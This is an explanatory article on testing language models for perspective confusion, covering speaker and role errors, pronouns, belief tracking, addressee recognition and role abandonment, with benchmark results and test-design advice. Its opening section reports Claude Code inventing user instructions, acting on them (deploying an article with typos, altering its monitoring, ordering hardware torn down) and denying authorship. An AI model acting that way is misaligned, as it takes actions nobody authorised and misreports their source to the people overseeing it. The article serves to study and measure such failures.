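# Tests for perspective confusion in language models: who said what, whom a pronoun means and who knows what

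## What perspective confusion is and how a test can reveal it

Perspective confusion is an error in which a language model mixes up the words, roles, pronouns, knowledge or beliefs of the participants in a text or conversation. A much-discussed case involves Claude Code, the program through which Anthropic's Claude models write and run software. In April, Gareth Dwyer (2026) reported in *Claude mixes up who said what* that Claude sometimes wrote messages to itself and then treated them as instructions from the user.

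Dwyer had first seen the error in January and described two incidents in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (2026). In one, Dwyer asked Claude to preview a draft article and list its five worst typos. Claude listed five, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked what had happened, Claude replied that Dwyer had written the message. In the other incident, after an incomplete search for cheap flights, Claude asked whether to search again and then answered as if it were the user, even promising to check the missing routes by hand. Dwyer fixed the damage easily both times. The April post adds a Reddit user's case with higher stakes, in which Claude wrote an order to tear down an H100 (an expensive AI processor) and attributed it to the user.

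Dwyer at first blamed the harness, the software that assembles a model's input and marks who each piece of text came from. In this explanation, the harness labelled Claude's internal reasoning as user text, and Claude relied on the label. An update to the same post casts doubt on this. Readers had seen similar errors with other interfaces and models, including chatgpt.com, which a bug in one company's harness would not explain. The errors also seemed to cluster in conversations close to the limit of what a model can take in at once. These reports are anecdotal, and nobody in them counted how often the error occurs.

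### How a chat model's input marks who is speaking

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it reads and writes, rather than as separate messages from separate people, and it continues that sequence. According to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*, the harness holds a list of messages, each with a role and a content, and a template converts the list into the sequence, with control tokens to mark where each role's text starts. These markers are a convention and can differ even between chat models built on the same base model. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, so that the model writes the assistant's reply next. If the harness leaves it out, some models will continue the user's message instead of answering it.

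OpenAI's format for its gpt-oss models has five roles. System text gives information such as the date and the amount of reasoning to do. Developer text contains the application builder's instructions, user text is normally the person's input, and assistant text is the model's output. Tool text is the output of a program the model has called. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the weather in Tokyo. The model writes a line of reasoning and then a call to a weather function, both under the assistant role, and the function's result (20 degrees, sunny) returns under the function's name. The input then contains text under all five roles, separated by markers.

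An agent that works alone for hours accumulates a lot of assistant and tool text with hardly any user text in between. Edward James Young, on the forum LessWrong, reports errors in this setting with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. While checking on training runs in a loop, Claude Code wrote messages to itself that opened with the word "Human", then changed its monitoring to follow the instructions in them. One commenter suggested that the role markers had failed and that Claude was in effect writing from inside the user's turn. That fits what happens when the closing marker is missing, but it is still a guess, since only the exact token sequence could show whether the harness or the model was at fault. Claude's own account doesn't help settle the question. When another commenter told Claude that a similar message was not theirs, Claude disowned it at once, whereas Dwyer had got a flat denial.

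Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that role labels affect what a model does with a piece of text. They planted a false claim in a model's own reasoning, repeated it word for word under a different role, and counted how often the model explicitly rejected it. On school-level arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. It rejected the claim in 86.7% of cases when a copy appeared in a block of system memory, but in only 3.3% when the copy appeared as a tool's response. Comparing the memory and tool conditions is more reliable than comparing either with the baseline, which had no second copy. The exact effect sizes deserve little weight because each condition had only 30 items and the models are no longer new.

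### Four errors and one example

Dwyer's case is an error about speakers and roles. Perspective confusion takes three other forms, and one short scene can produce all four. Dev, Amy, Ben and Carol are on a call.

1. Dev tells Amy, Ben and Carol that the meeting is in Room 1.
2. Carol leaves the call.
3. Dev tells Amy and Ben that the meeting is in Room 2.
4. Ben leaves the call, and then Carol returns.
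5. Dev tells Amy and Carol that the meeting is in Room 3.

Nobody learns anything outside the call, and we assume that everyone believes the latest announcement they heard. For the pronoun question, we also assume that Dev's last announcement ends with "I'll see you both there."

| Error | Question | Right answer | Typical wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong speaker or role | Who said that the meeting was in Room 2? | Dev | Ben |
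| Wrong referent of a pronoun | Whom does Dev mean by "you both"? | Amy and Carol | Amy and Ben |
| Wrong holder of knowledge | Where does Ben think the meeting is? | Room 2 | Room 3 |
| Wrong nested belief | Where does Carol think Ben thinks the meeting is? | Room 1 | Room 2 |

A model makes an error of speaker or role when it credits words to the wrong participant or takes another participant's role, as Claude did when it answered for Dwyer. In the scene, crediting Ben with the announcement about Room 2 would be such an error, because he only heard it. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which classifies errors in summaries of dialogue, has one category for swapped speakers, "speaker misattribution", and another for summaries that leave the speaker out, "viewpoint distortion". An example of the second would be a summary that reports as fact that the meeting is in Room 2, when the conversation contains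 only Dev's statement that it is. Mistaking the speaker can also affect what an assistant does. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants among several people, describes voice assistants that mistook a nearby speaker for their main user, so that a stranger's remark could change a request or give access to the user's information.

Pronoun errors overlap with this, because "I" and "you" are indexicals, words whose meaning depends on who is speaking to whom. To resolve "you both", a model has to work out whom Dev is speaking to. At step 3 the same words would have meant Amy and Ben, but by step 5 Ben has left and Carol is back. Words such as "he", "she" and "they" pose a different problem, because the model must link them to someone mentioned earlier in the text.

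The third question is about knowledge. Ben left before Dev mentioned Room 3, so a model that answers "Room 3" makes an omniscient error, which means it credits a person with information that only the reader or someone else has. The scene has three rooms so that this error can be told apart from others. An answer of "Room 1" would also be wrong, but it would point to a different fault, such as losing track of the second announcement.

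The nested question is harder. Its answer is Room 1, the last room that Carol knows Ben heard, because they were on the call together only for the first announcement. Carol missed the second, and Ben had left by the time she came back. A model that answers "Room 2" gives Ben's actual belief and wrongly assumes that Carol knows about the announcement she missed. A model that answers "Room 3" attributes Carol's own belief to Ben. A careful respondent might object that Carol cannot be sure what Dev told Ben while she was away, so the test's designer should decide in advance whether to accept that objection. A question's order is the number of people whose beliefs it nests, so this question is second order and the one about Ben alone is first order. Order can overstate a question's difficulty. "Where does Amy think Carol thinks the meeting is?" is also second order, but the last announcement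 is enough to answer it. For this reason, You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, count the distinct events behind a question's successive layers and call the result its effective order.

### The false-belief task and the omniscient reader

Questions about what Ben or Carol believes belong to an older line of research, on theory of mind. David Premack and Guy Woodruff defined theory of mind in 1978 as the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. The standard test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In their best-known story, a boy named Maxi puts chocolate in a box, and his mother moves it to another box while he is out of the room. A child who has watched this must say where Maxi will look. To answer correctly, the child has to set aside their own knowledge and go by what Maxi knows.

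PsychTable's online entry *Theory of Mind* reproduces the study's abstract, which gives the results for two such stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds. Poor memory explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds who went wrong had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases. In later work, children pass the standard task at around age four. Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants' to children's appreciation of belief*, also discuss evidence that infants are sensitive to false beliefs much earlier, and the debate over how to interpret that sensitivity.

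*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests of theory of mind in language models descend from this design. A model that reads a transcript is in much the same position as the child, because it has everything that anyone said, including what Ben did not hear. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the model in its tests as an omniscient observer. In one of its conversations, Kailey goes for coffee while the others talk about Linda's golden retriever. Asked what breed Kailey thinks the dog is, a model should answer that Kailey does not know. The transcript never states this, so the model has to infer it from Kailey's absence instead of giving the breed mentioned in its input.

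Test scores also show this pull toward the true answer. In *DIAMONDs*, Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 conversations in which people come and go while budgets and quantities change. The models answered 80.0% of questions correctly when the question drew on the whole conversation, but 55.1% when it asked for one participant's view. When that participant held a false belief, accuracy fell to 27.0%. Part of the drop may come from the extra information the models had to track rather than from the pull of the true answer. Those models are now old, but the problem persists. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had 11 open-weight models speak as game characters who could not hear, or could not understand, something said nearby. The characters used the content of unheard speech at a rate 72 percentage points above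 guessing, and of speech in a language they didn't know at a rate 67 points above guessing.

Zhang's result is informative because most of these models had read the scene correctly. In the foreign-language scenes, ten of the 11 could state in at least 87% of cases that the character did not understand the speech, but then wrote the character's line as though it did. Zhang suggests that the error comes partly from fiction, because novels routinely translate foreign speech for the reader and report what the characters failed to notice. When models wrote the line as the scene's author, they leaked nearly as much as when they played the character, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The error is avoidable, since GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed within about one point of the guessing rate on the main tests, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36 points in one condition.

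### Probes, control questions and matched pairs

Each of the four questions about the call is a probe, a question or task built to reveal one specific kind of error. A single probe proves little. A model that puts Ben in Room 3 may have made an omniscient error, or it may have overlooked the line in which Ben leaves. A model may also answer correctly by using a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the perspective-taking that the question is meant to test. The speaker question above has an obvious shortcut, because Dev makes every announcement and a model could therefore be right every time by answering "Dev" to any question about who said something.

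Control questions deal with the first problem. A control question resembles the probe but does not need the tested ability. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used several in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* Sally, a doll, puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. The experimenters asked where Sally would look for the marble. As controls, they also asked which doll was which, where the marble really was, and where it had been at the beginning. All 61 children answered the control questions correctly. On the question about Sally's belief, 23 of 27 typically developing children and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome succeeded in both trials, while 16 of 20 autistic children failed both. Since those 16 had passed every control, confusion about the dolls or forgetfulness could not account for their failure. They also answered the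 belief question by pointing to the marble's true location each time, even when it was moved to the experimenter's pocket in the second trial, which rules out random pointing and a habit of choosing the box.

In the call example, two suitable control questions are "Which room did Dev name last?" and "Who was on the call when Dev named Room 3?" If a model answers both correctly but still says Ben will go to Room 3, it had the facts it needed and failed to apply them to Ben. If it lists Ben among those present, it had already made a mistake about who was on the call.

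Shortcuts can be dealt with by using matched pairs, which are two items that differ only in the feature under test, so that a model following a fixed habit cannot get both right. For example, the second version of the scene could have Ben stay until the end, in which case he thinks the meeting is in Room 3. A model that always names the last room gets this version right and the original wrong. A neater change would be to have Amy leave at step 4 instead of Ben, so that Dev gives the last announcement to Ben and Carol. The two versions then have the same length and sequence of events, with only the names exchanged. For the speaker question, the second version would have Amy announce Room 2, and a model that always answers "Dev" would get it wrong.

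Zhang estimates the guessing rate from pairs of scenes. Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. For example, one version has a mirror in the warehouse, and the other has a different object somewhere else. Replies that name the twin's fact can only be guesses, so Zhang subtracts their share from the share of replies that name the scene's own fact, which gives a character who always suggests the warehouse a score of zero.

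## Testing who is speaking, who is addressed and which role the model holds

A reading test gives the model a transcript and asks about the people in it. A role test has the model play one of those people and checks whether it stays in that role. Passing a reading test does not guarantee passing a role test. In Zhang's foreign-language scenes, most models could describe a character's situation correctly but made mistakes when speaking as that character.

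### Questions about who said what, to whom and for whom

Suppose Dev tells Amy, "Ben asked me to let you know that Carol can't come on Friday." Dev is the speaker, Amy is the listener, Ben asked for the message to be passed on, and Carol is the person it is about. A test can include questions about each of them.

| Question | Right answer | A telling wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who told Amy about Friday? | Dev | Ben, who sent the message but did not deliver it |
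| Whom did Dev tell? | Amy | Carol, whom Dev only mentioned |
| On whose behalf did Dev speak? | Ben | Dev, as if the message were his own |
| Who can't come on Friday? | Carol | Dev, as if he were talking about himself |

Each question has a different answer, so a wrong name shows what the model mixed up. If Dev had said "I can't come on Friday", he would have been the right answer to three of the four questions, and a model that confuses speakers with the people they talk about would have passed.

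*SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds part of this distinction into a memory system for group chats. Each record has a source (the person who supplied the information) and an owner (the person it concerns). If Alice believes that Bob has agreed to something, Alice is the source and Bob the owner. A test with relayed messages also needs a label for the person on whose behalf the source spoke.

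Most transcripts print the speaker's name in front of each line, so a model can find who said something by searching for the matching words and copying the name beside them. This is harder when two people say nearly the same thing, one person quotes another, or the question paraphrases the line. Swapping Ben and Carol in Dev's sentence gives a matched pair.

If the model took part in the conversation, some questions should be about its own lines, because Dwyer complained that Claude attributed its own text to the user. "The user" should be the right answer about as often as "the assistant".

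### Deciding whom a line addresses

The addressee, the person a speaker is talking to, is harder to establish because speakers often don't specify one. In *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (Mori, Inoue and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labeled the addressee of 3,078 turns from recorded Japanese discussions among three people. The options were one of the participants, everyone, whoever wants to respond, nobody, someone outside the conversation, or "unknown". Annotators could base their choice on names, wording, links to earlier turns, gaze and gestures, but not on anything that happened after the turn. That last rule is worth copying because annotators who know who spoke next may record who answered instead of who was meant to.

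Even with video, the annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Much of the disagreement was over whether a speaker meant one person or everyone. Mori and colleagues merged "whoever" into "everyone", took the majority label and dropped the 134 turns that had no majority. They also suspect that some of the disagreement is not error, because a speaker can address one listener more than another. A measure of how strongly each listener was addressed predicted listeners' behaviour better than a yes-or-no label did. Leaving out the turns on which careful people disagree, or at least scoring them separately, would therefore give a cleaner answer key.

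*An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (Inoue, Lala and colleagues, January 2025) describes an early test on similar recordings. GPT-4o was given short stretches of transcript and asked whether the last turn addressed participant A, B or C, or O if anyone might speak next. It was right on 80.9% of 387 turns, but O was the right answer for 312 of them, so a program that always answered O would have done almost as well, at 80.6%.

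On the 75 turns that addressed a particular person, GPT-4o named the right one nine times and answered O 60 times. When Inoue and colleagues added information about where the speaker was looking, GPT-4o identified three more addressees correctly. But it also named a person on 33 of the open turns, up from eight, and its accuracy fell to 75.2%. Software had estimated the gaze from video using a rough rule, so the drop may be due to the gaze data as much as to the model.

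Recorded conversation remains difficult for models newer than GPT-4o. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of four-person design meetings from the AMI corpus, a standard collection. Models had to identify whether a speaker was addressing one participant, the group, or nobody in particular. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the audio and video, did better than models that had only text, but worse than people. The people did not do especially well either, and they were not native speakers of English, the language of the meetings.

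In that test, "group" was the right answer for 47.6% of utterances in the full set but only 28.2% in the two meetings that people also labelled, so a model's score on one set is not comparable with a human score on the other. The labels are also approximate. The corpus attaches addressees to stretches of words, and Fukuda and colleagues converted these into one label per utterance. They labelled utterances without any annotation "none", although some of these may have had an addressee that was never annotated.

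*BEARING* (November 2026) reports similar results with newer methods. Always answering "group" was right on 47.2% of utterances, while the best models reached 55–56% and a small classifier that used turn-taking, gaze and wording reached 54.5%. Naming the last other person to speak was right on 42.4%. On the AMI meetings, however, this rule matched a 27-billion-parameter model on macro-F1, a score that weights every label equally, however rare. Addressee tests should report such a score alongside plain accuracy, as well as the result of always giving the most common answer.

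When annotators agree only moderately on who is being addressed, a low score reflects both the model's mistakes and uncertainty in the answer key. These results therefore don't show that current models are very bad at the task.

### A test with clear turns and conflicting cues

One way around this is to choose the addressee first and write the conversation afterwards. Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) did this in October with LOOKAWAY, a set of 40 scripted conversations in a virtual room, described in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*. Each conversation has two characters and an AI agent, which must either reply or stay silent on every turn. A program chose the addressee of each of the 1,200 turns, and a language model wrote the words to fit.

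The wording makes the addressee clear on 880 of these turns, of which 240 are addressed to the agent and 640 to the other character. Of the three models tested, qwen3.6 was right on 99.5% of these turns and mistral-small3.2 on 98.6%. The third, nemotron3, replied on every turn addressed to the agent, but also on 61.9% of those addressed to the other character. For example, it often replied when Tom said "Fair enough, Robin, let's lock down those milestones." Its overall accuracy works out at about 55%, well below the 73% that an agent would get by never speaking. If the test had contained only turns addressed to the agent, nemotron3 would have had a perfect score, so a test of whether a model knows when it is being addressed also needs many turns addressed to someone else.

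The other 320 turns are deliberately ambiguous. Half are meant for the agent and half for the other character, so always replying and never replying both score 50%. For some runs, Al-Ratrout and colleagues added a line to the prompt describing where each person was facing. The speaker faced the intended addressee on 200 of the ambiguous turns and someone else on the other 120. The researchers left out nemotron3, which had failed the basic check. The table gives accuracy when the agent also had the current speaker's profile.

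| Model | Speaker faces the addressee: without → with the line | Speaker faces someone else: without → with the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| qwen3.6 | 56.0% → 99.5% | 55.0% → 9.2% |
| mistral-small3.2 | 70.0% → 96.5% | 62.5% → 11.7% |

Both models followed the direction the speaker was facing on most of the conflicting turns (85.0–94.2% across all these runs), including when the agent had both characters' profiles. Warning qwen3.6 that the direction could mislead lowered its rate of following it from 90.8% to 85.0%, and telling it to rely on the conversation in case of conflict lowered the rate further, to 81.7%. These warnings also reduced accuracy somewhat on the turns where the direction was right.

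It is doubtful that the 9.2% shows a dramatic failure, because the wording of these turns deliberately gives no clue to the addressee. When four people read 35 of the ambiguous turns without the line about where the speaker is looking, they were right 54.5% of the time, no better than chance. Telling the model to rely on the conversation therefore gives it little useful evidence. If the words don't favour anyone, the best evidence is where the speaker is looking, and a sensible person would use it too.

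The result does show that these models will act on a single explicit cue, which matters if the cue comes from a faulty sensor. Testing whether a model can overrule such a cue would require turns in which the words clearly contradict it, such as a speaker saying "Robin, could you send me the file?" while facing the agent. LOOKAWAY has no such turns, because the speaker faces the person being addressed in all of its clear turns.

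The same study also tests whether the agent answers about the right person. On 120 turns, one character asks the agent about the other, as when Emery asks what Robin likes to do in her free time. Al-Ratrout and colleagues gave each pair opposite traits, such as liking or disliking spicy food or crowds, so that an answer about the wrong person would stand out. When the agent had only the questioner's profile, 29.8% of qwen3.6's answers and 28.8% of mistral-small3.2's used facts about the questioner and none about the other character. With both profiles, these shares fell to 6.5% and 8.6%. Most of the errors seem to come from missing information, which the models replaced with facts from the profile they had. Neither model made the reverse error in any of 1,939 answers about the speaker.

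### When the right answer depends on who is asking

In a group chat, two people can ask the same question and need different answers. "Token" may mean a piece of text to one colleague and a login credential to another, and "my deadline" depends on who says it. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, May 2026) tests how models handle this. It uses invented workplace chats from four industries, with 30,000 messages for each industry, and every question identifies the person asking it.

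The chats are too long for a model to read in one go, so the test compares memory systems. These are programs that store a conversation and pick out material for a model to read when a question arrives. GPT-5 wrote the answer in every case and also judged whether it was correct. A manual check of 100 of these judgements found one mistake. The questions fall into six categories.

| Category | What the system must do | Best score |
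| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Combine evidence from distant messages | 42.3% |
| Knowledge update | Follow a decision that the group later changed | 27.1% |
| Term ambiguity | Connect the asker's wording with a colleague's different wording | 37.7% |
| User-implicit reasoning | Work out whom "I" or "my" refers to and use that person's history | 46.9% |
| Temporal reasoning | Place events by date or by phrases such as "this Friday" | 54.9% |
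| Abstention | Decline to answer when the chat lacks the information | 82.6% |

Hindsight, the best system overall, averaged 46.0%. BM25, a keyword search over the unchanged messages, reached 43.2% and beat the other four agent memory systems. On questions that refer to the asker only as "I" or "my", the best agent memory system only matched a plain semantic search.

Yang and colleagues kept a question only if a simpler search-based system got it wrong, and rewrote the ones it got right to make them harder, so these scores don't measure how often such systems would fail in an office. The category most relevant to perspective confusion is also small. Its published percentages are all consistent with a total of 49 questions, so a single answer shifts the score by about two points.

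Some wrong answers occur because the model never received the message it needed, not because it confused the speakers. Yang and colleagues identified these cases by checking whether the system had retrieved the supporting message. Excluding abstention questions, retrieval failed on 41–79% of questions, depending on the system and industry. In another 7–24%, the model had the message and still answered wrongly. Most of the low scores therefore reflect failed retrieval. The exception was term ambiguity, where accuracy was mostly below 40% even when the system retrieved the right message.

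The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart in a single answer. In one example, a compliance officer asked, "Who do I need aligned on formatting rules" for a plan, having earlier written that Finance and Data Engineering had to agree on them. Keyword search found that message and led to the right answer. Mem0, which condenses messages into short notes, instead returned notes on unrelated messages, some little more than a topic label, and the model guessed "Legal, Risk, and Reporting teams". This was a memory failure, but the loss of information about the speaker contributed to it.

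HippoRAG, which links stored facts in a network, retrieved requests that two other colleagues had made about the same problem. The model combined their lists and presented the result as the officer's own. It had no way of finding the right answer, and the best it could have done was to say so. Its mistake still looks like speaker confusion, because it treated other people's requests as the officer's.

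To distinguish memory failures from speaker confusion, a tester can repeat each failed question with the missing message supplied and its author clearly marked. If the model now answers correctly, the memory system was at fault. If it doesn't, the tester can check whether its answer would have been right for a different participant, which points to speaker confusion. The tester can also ask the same question in another person's name. If the system gives both people the same answer when their answers should differ, it is ignoring who is asking.

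Keeping better track of speakers has so far brought only a small and uncertain improvement. In September, Zheng and colleagues reported that their system, which records the source and owner of each fact, scored 47.9% on GroupMemBench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 44.6% for keyword search. With GPT-5.6-luna, keyword search scored higher, at 46.2% to their system's 42.7%.

### Testing whether a model keeps its own role

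*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, first posted in November 2025) reports the most detailed test of whether a model keeps its role over a whole conversation, which reading tests cannot show. In the paper, "echoing" means that an agent abandons its assigned role and takes on its conversation partner's.

1. One model plays a customer and another a seller, in hotel booking, car sales or the purchase of industrial supplies. Each gets private instructions and a private scoring rule. The hotel customer, for instance, wants a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150 a night and gains a point for every dollar saved. The hotel's agent gains points for profit and for selling extras.
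2. The agents exchange messages and see nothing else of each other. Either can look things up or record an offer with its own tools, and either can end the conversation.
3. The role prompt comes in three strengths. The minimal version just assigns the role of customer agent. The behavioural version adds that the agent should act like someone who needs a room and wants good value. The strongest version adds a boundary, telling the customer "you are not responsible for the hotel's business success".
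4. The conversation continues until the agents finish or each has had 12 turns. The researchers paired 22 customer configurations (models at various reasoning settings) with three seller configurations, and ran every pairing at least ten times, for more than 2,500 conversations in all.
5. A judge model, GPT-4o, reads each completed conversation along with a description of both roles. It decides whether either agent left its role and, if so, names the agent and the first message that was out of role.

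In the clearest cases, an agent takes on the other party's role. In one conversation, a hotel's agent confirmed a room for $140. The customer agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the confirmation to the hotel and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" In another, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to buy battery cells. When the supplier could not find them in its catalogue, o3 wrote a sales offer for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each.

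Echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates, 64–73%, whatever the prompt. GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10% in the three settings. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply purchases, so a test in a single setting could have made it look either poor or fairly reliable. Model size did not predict the rate, since the two Llama 3.1 models, which are small or mid-sized, had rates of 9.1% and 11.5%. All of these models are now at least a generation old, so the figures should not be taken as estimates for current ones.

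Reasoning before answering helped very little. Models that did so echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for those that did not. The rate was nearly the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort (32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9%). A possible reason appears in one reasoning record, where a customer agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro referred to the hotel's agent as "the user", as though the customer agent were an assistant serving the hotel. Such records don't reliably show how a model reaches its reply, but this one fits the researchers' suspicion that models learn to act as service providers during training and slip back into that role when asked to play the customer.

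They also point out that customers echoed more often than sellers. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose the three seller configurations partly for their low echoing rates, while the customers included the models that echoed most. Assigning every model to both roles equally often would settle the question, but it would cost much more.

The wording of the prompts may also explain some of the errors. A model could take "customer agent" to mean a customer service worker. In the hotel setting, all three versions also tell the customer that it has "flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which sounds like an instruction to the hotel. The strongest prompt adds a clear boundary but keeps that line. Since GPT-5 rarely echoed under the same instructions, the differences between models are probably real, but the absolute rates might well have been lower if the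 prompt had said "you are a traveller looking for a room".

Echoing usually began late, on average at turn 7.6. Shekkizhar and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's hold on its role weakens as the conversation grows. Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar pattern in *Under the Surface*, which examined simulated conversations where one model gave instructions and another carried them out. The models sometimes swapped roles, an error the paper calls role-flipping. In one case, an accountant was supposed to direct an actor who helped with the books, but ended up doing the data entry while the actor asked for the next request. Flips were rare in the first six messages, and conversations that contained one averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 overall. The rate varied up to tenfold depending on the occupation the instructing model had to play.

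Neither study proves that length is the cause. A longer conversation has more chances for a flip, so conversations with flips would be longer on average even if the risk per message never changed. In the echoing study, most completed conversations ended before the tenth turn. An error at turn seven or eight often occurs when the seller confirms the deal, and a confirmation is easy to repeat. A test could separate the two explanations by adding several turns of harmless discussion before the offer. Echoing should appear during the added turns if length is the cause, but occur later, along with the deal, if the confirmation is.

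A test that checks only whether the agents complete their task will miss echoing. About 93% of the conversations ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers looked for echoing only among those, so every case they counted would have passed as a success. In one car sale, the dealer's agent offered a car for $35,500 and a backup camera for another $500. The customer's agent replied as if it were the dealer, "I can include the backup camera for you", and named a total of $35,000. The dealer's agent accepted. The buyer got a better price than the one offered, so even a check of the final price would not have revealed the error, which is visible only in the messages.

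This makes the result depend heavily on the judge. People who reviewed 150 of the conversations using the judge's instructions agreed with its verdict in 91.1% of cases. But when Shekkizhar and colleagues gave another sample to four different judge models, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% of the conversations and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. The ranking of the tested models may stay the same with a different judge, but a figure such as 32.8% would not. The section on scoring covers how to correct a rate for the judge's errors. Having the judge identify the first message out of role is a good safeguard, because a person can then check the verdict without rereading the whole conversation.

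The judge also needs a definition of echoing that suits the setting. The researchers found less echoing in a set of medical consultations, with rates of 2% for GPT-5 and 15–18% for the Gemini models, although Llama 3.1 8B reached 30%. Echoing is harder to identify in these consultations because a patient may discuss their own test results without taking on the doctor's role. Conversations between buyers and sellers are easier to score, since a customer would not normally welcome guests to a hotel.

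The most effective remedy in the study was a change to the reply format. Each agent had to fill in two fields, one with a short description of its role and one with its message, and the software passed on only the message. With this format, echoing fell to 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet configurations. The researchers did not try it on the Gemini 2.5 models, which included the model that echoed most often, so the 9% is not directly comparable with the averages for all models. The role field can also help testers diagnose errors. If it contains "customer" but the message is written from the hotel's side, the model had its role available and failed to apply it.

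As another remedy, the software added a reminder of the agent's role to the end of the agent's own last message in its history every few turns. This backfired because agents began to copy the reminder into their replies. One customer agent told the hotel that its reservation was confirmed, asked whether it could help with anything else, and then repeated the reminder that it was a customer agent. Because the reminder appeared among the model's own words, it served as an example of how to write a message as much as an instruction.

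## Testing pronouns in conversations with several people

Pronouns need two kinds of test, one for "I" and "you" and one for "he", "she" and "they". A model may pass one and fail the other, so a single pronoun score would not show which kind of pronoun it got wrong.

### "I" and "you" in reported speech

Suppose Ben is telling Carol about a conversation with Amy. If he says, 'Amy said, "I will bring the projector"', "I" means Amy because Ben is quoting her. If he says, 'Amy said that I will bring the projector', "I" means Ben. Carol's knowledge of Amy and Ben doesn't change whom "I" refers to in either sentence.

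Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025) explain in *Un-considering Contextual Information* that, unlike "I", "he" can refer to different people depending on the context. In "John told Bill that he should get promoted", most readers will take "he" to mean Bill if they know that John is humble, and John if they know that John is arrogant. If the sentence had "I" instead of "he", it would be about the speaker, whatever John is like.

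Quotation marks can't be heard in speech, so if a transcript reads "Amy said I will bring the projector", "I" could mean either Amy or the person reporting her words. A test item should therefore include either quotation marks, so that "I" means Amy, or the word "that", so that "I" means the person reporting.

The English Indexical Dataset, which Oğuz and colleagues released in June 2025, tests whether a model applies the rule when the story tempts it to do otherwise. Each sentence comes in four versions. It either quotes the other person or doesn't, and the story before it favours either the right reading or the wrong one. With the projector, the four cells would look like this:

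| Ben's sentence | Ben has just mentioned that the projector is in his office | Ben has just mentioned that Amy owns the projector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Amy said that I will bring the projector" | Ben (the story helps) | Ben (the story misleads) |
| 'Amy said "I will bring the projector"' | Amy (the story misleads) | Amy (the story helps) |

A model that always picks the person the story favours gets two of the four cells right, and so does a model that always picks Ben. To get all four right, a model has to take account of the quotation marks.

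The dataset has 1,600 two-choice questions, built from 100 sentences each for "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". GPT-4o wrote the items, and Oğuz and colleagues checked a quarter of them by hand. They tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.

The four models averaged 99% on unquoted sentences with "I", so a misleading story hardly affected them. On quoted sentences, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged more than 94% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89%, but DeepSeek V3 fell to 17% when the story favoured the narrator. In one such item, the narrator, Stephen, explains that his friend Adam knows how hard Stephen works and always encourages him. Adam then says, "I will get good grades on the final exams". Here "I" means Adam, but DeepSeek V3 usually chose the narrator in items of this kind.

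Even when the story favoured the right answer, DeepSeek V3 reached only 78% on quoted sentences. It seems to have been influenced by the story and also to have leaned towards the narrator regardless. The narrator is the right answer for every unquoted sentence, so its high score there is weak evidence that it knew the rule. An average would have hidden most of this. If DeepSeek V3 scored about 99% in both unquoted cells, its average over all four was roughly 73%, a mediocre score that doesn't reveal the 17% in one cell.

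The models generally did worse with "you". The narrator first gives the model a name, for example "I will call you Ryan", and then says, "Dylan told Samuel that Gregory saw you at a conference." Here "you" means Ryan, but if the sentence quotes Dylan's words directly, it means Samuel, because Dylan was talking to him. All four models scored lower when the story favoured the wrong person and when the sentence contained a direct quotation. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 92% without quotation marks but fell to the other models' level with them.

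Part of the difference in scores between "I" and "you" may come from how the items are written. The "I" items only require the model to read about Stephen and Adam, while the "you" items also require it to accept that it is Ryan, which involves some of the role-keeping from the previous section. A tester could check this by having the narrator talk to a third character instead of the model. If scores on "you" rise, the assigned name was part of the difficulty.

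A model that always gives the same type of answer can appear skilled if it is tested on only one type of sentence. In the tests of "tomorrow", Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the same type of answer every time, so they scored 100% on unquoted sentences and zero on quoted ones. The section on scoring covers how to correct for this.

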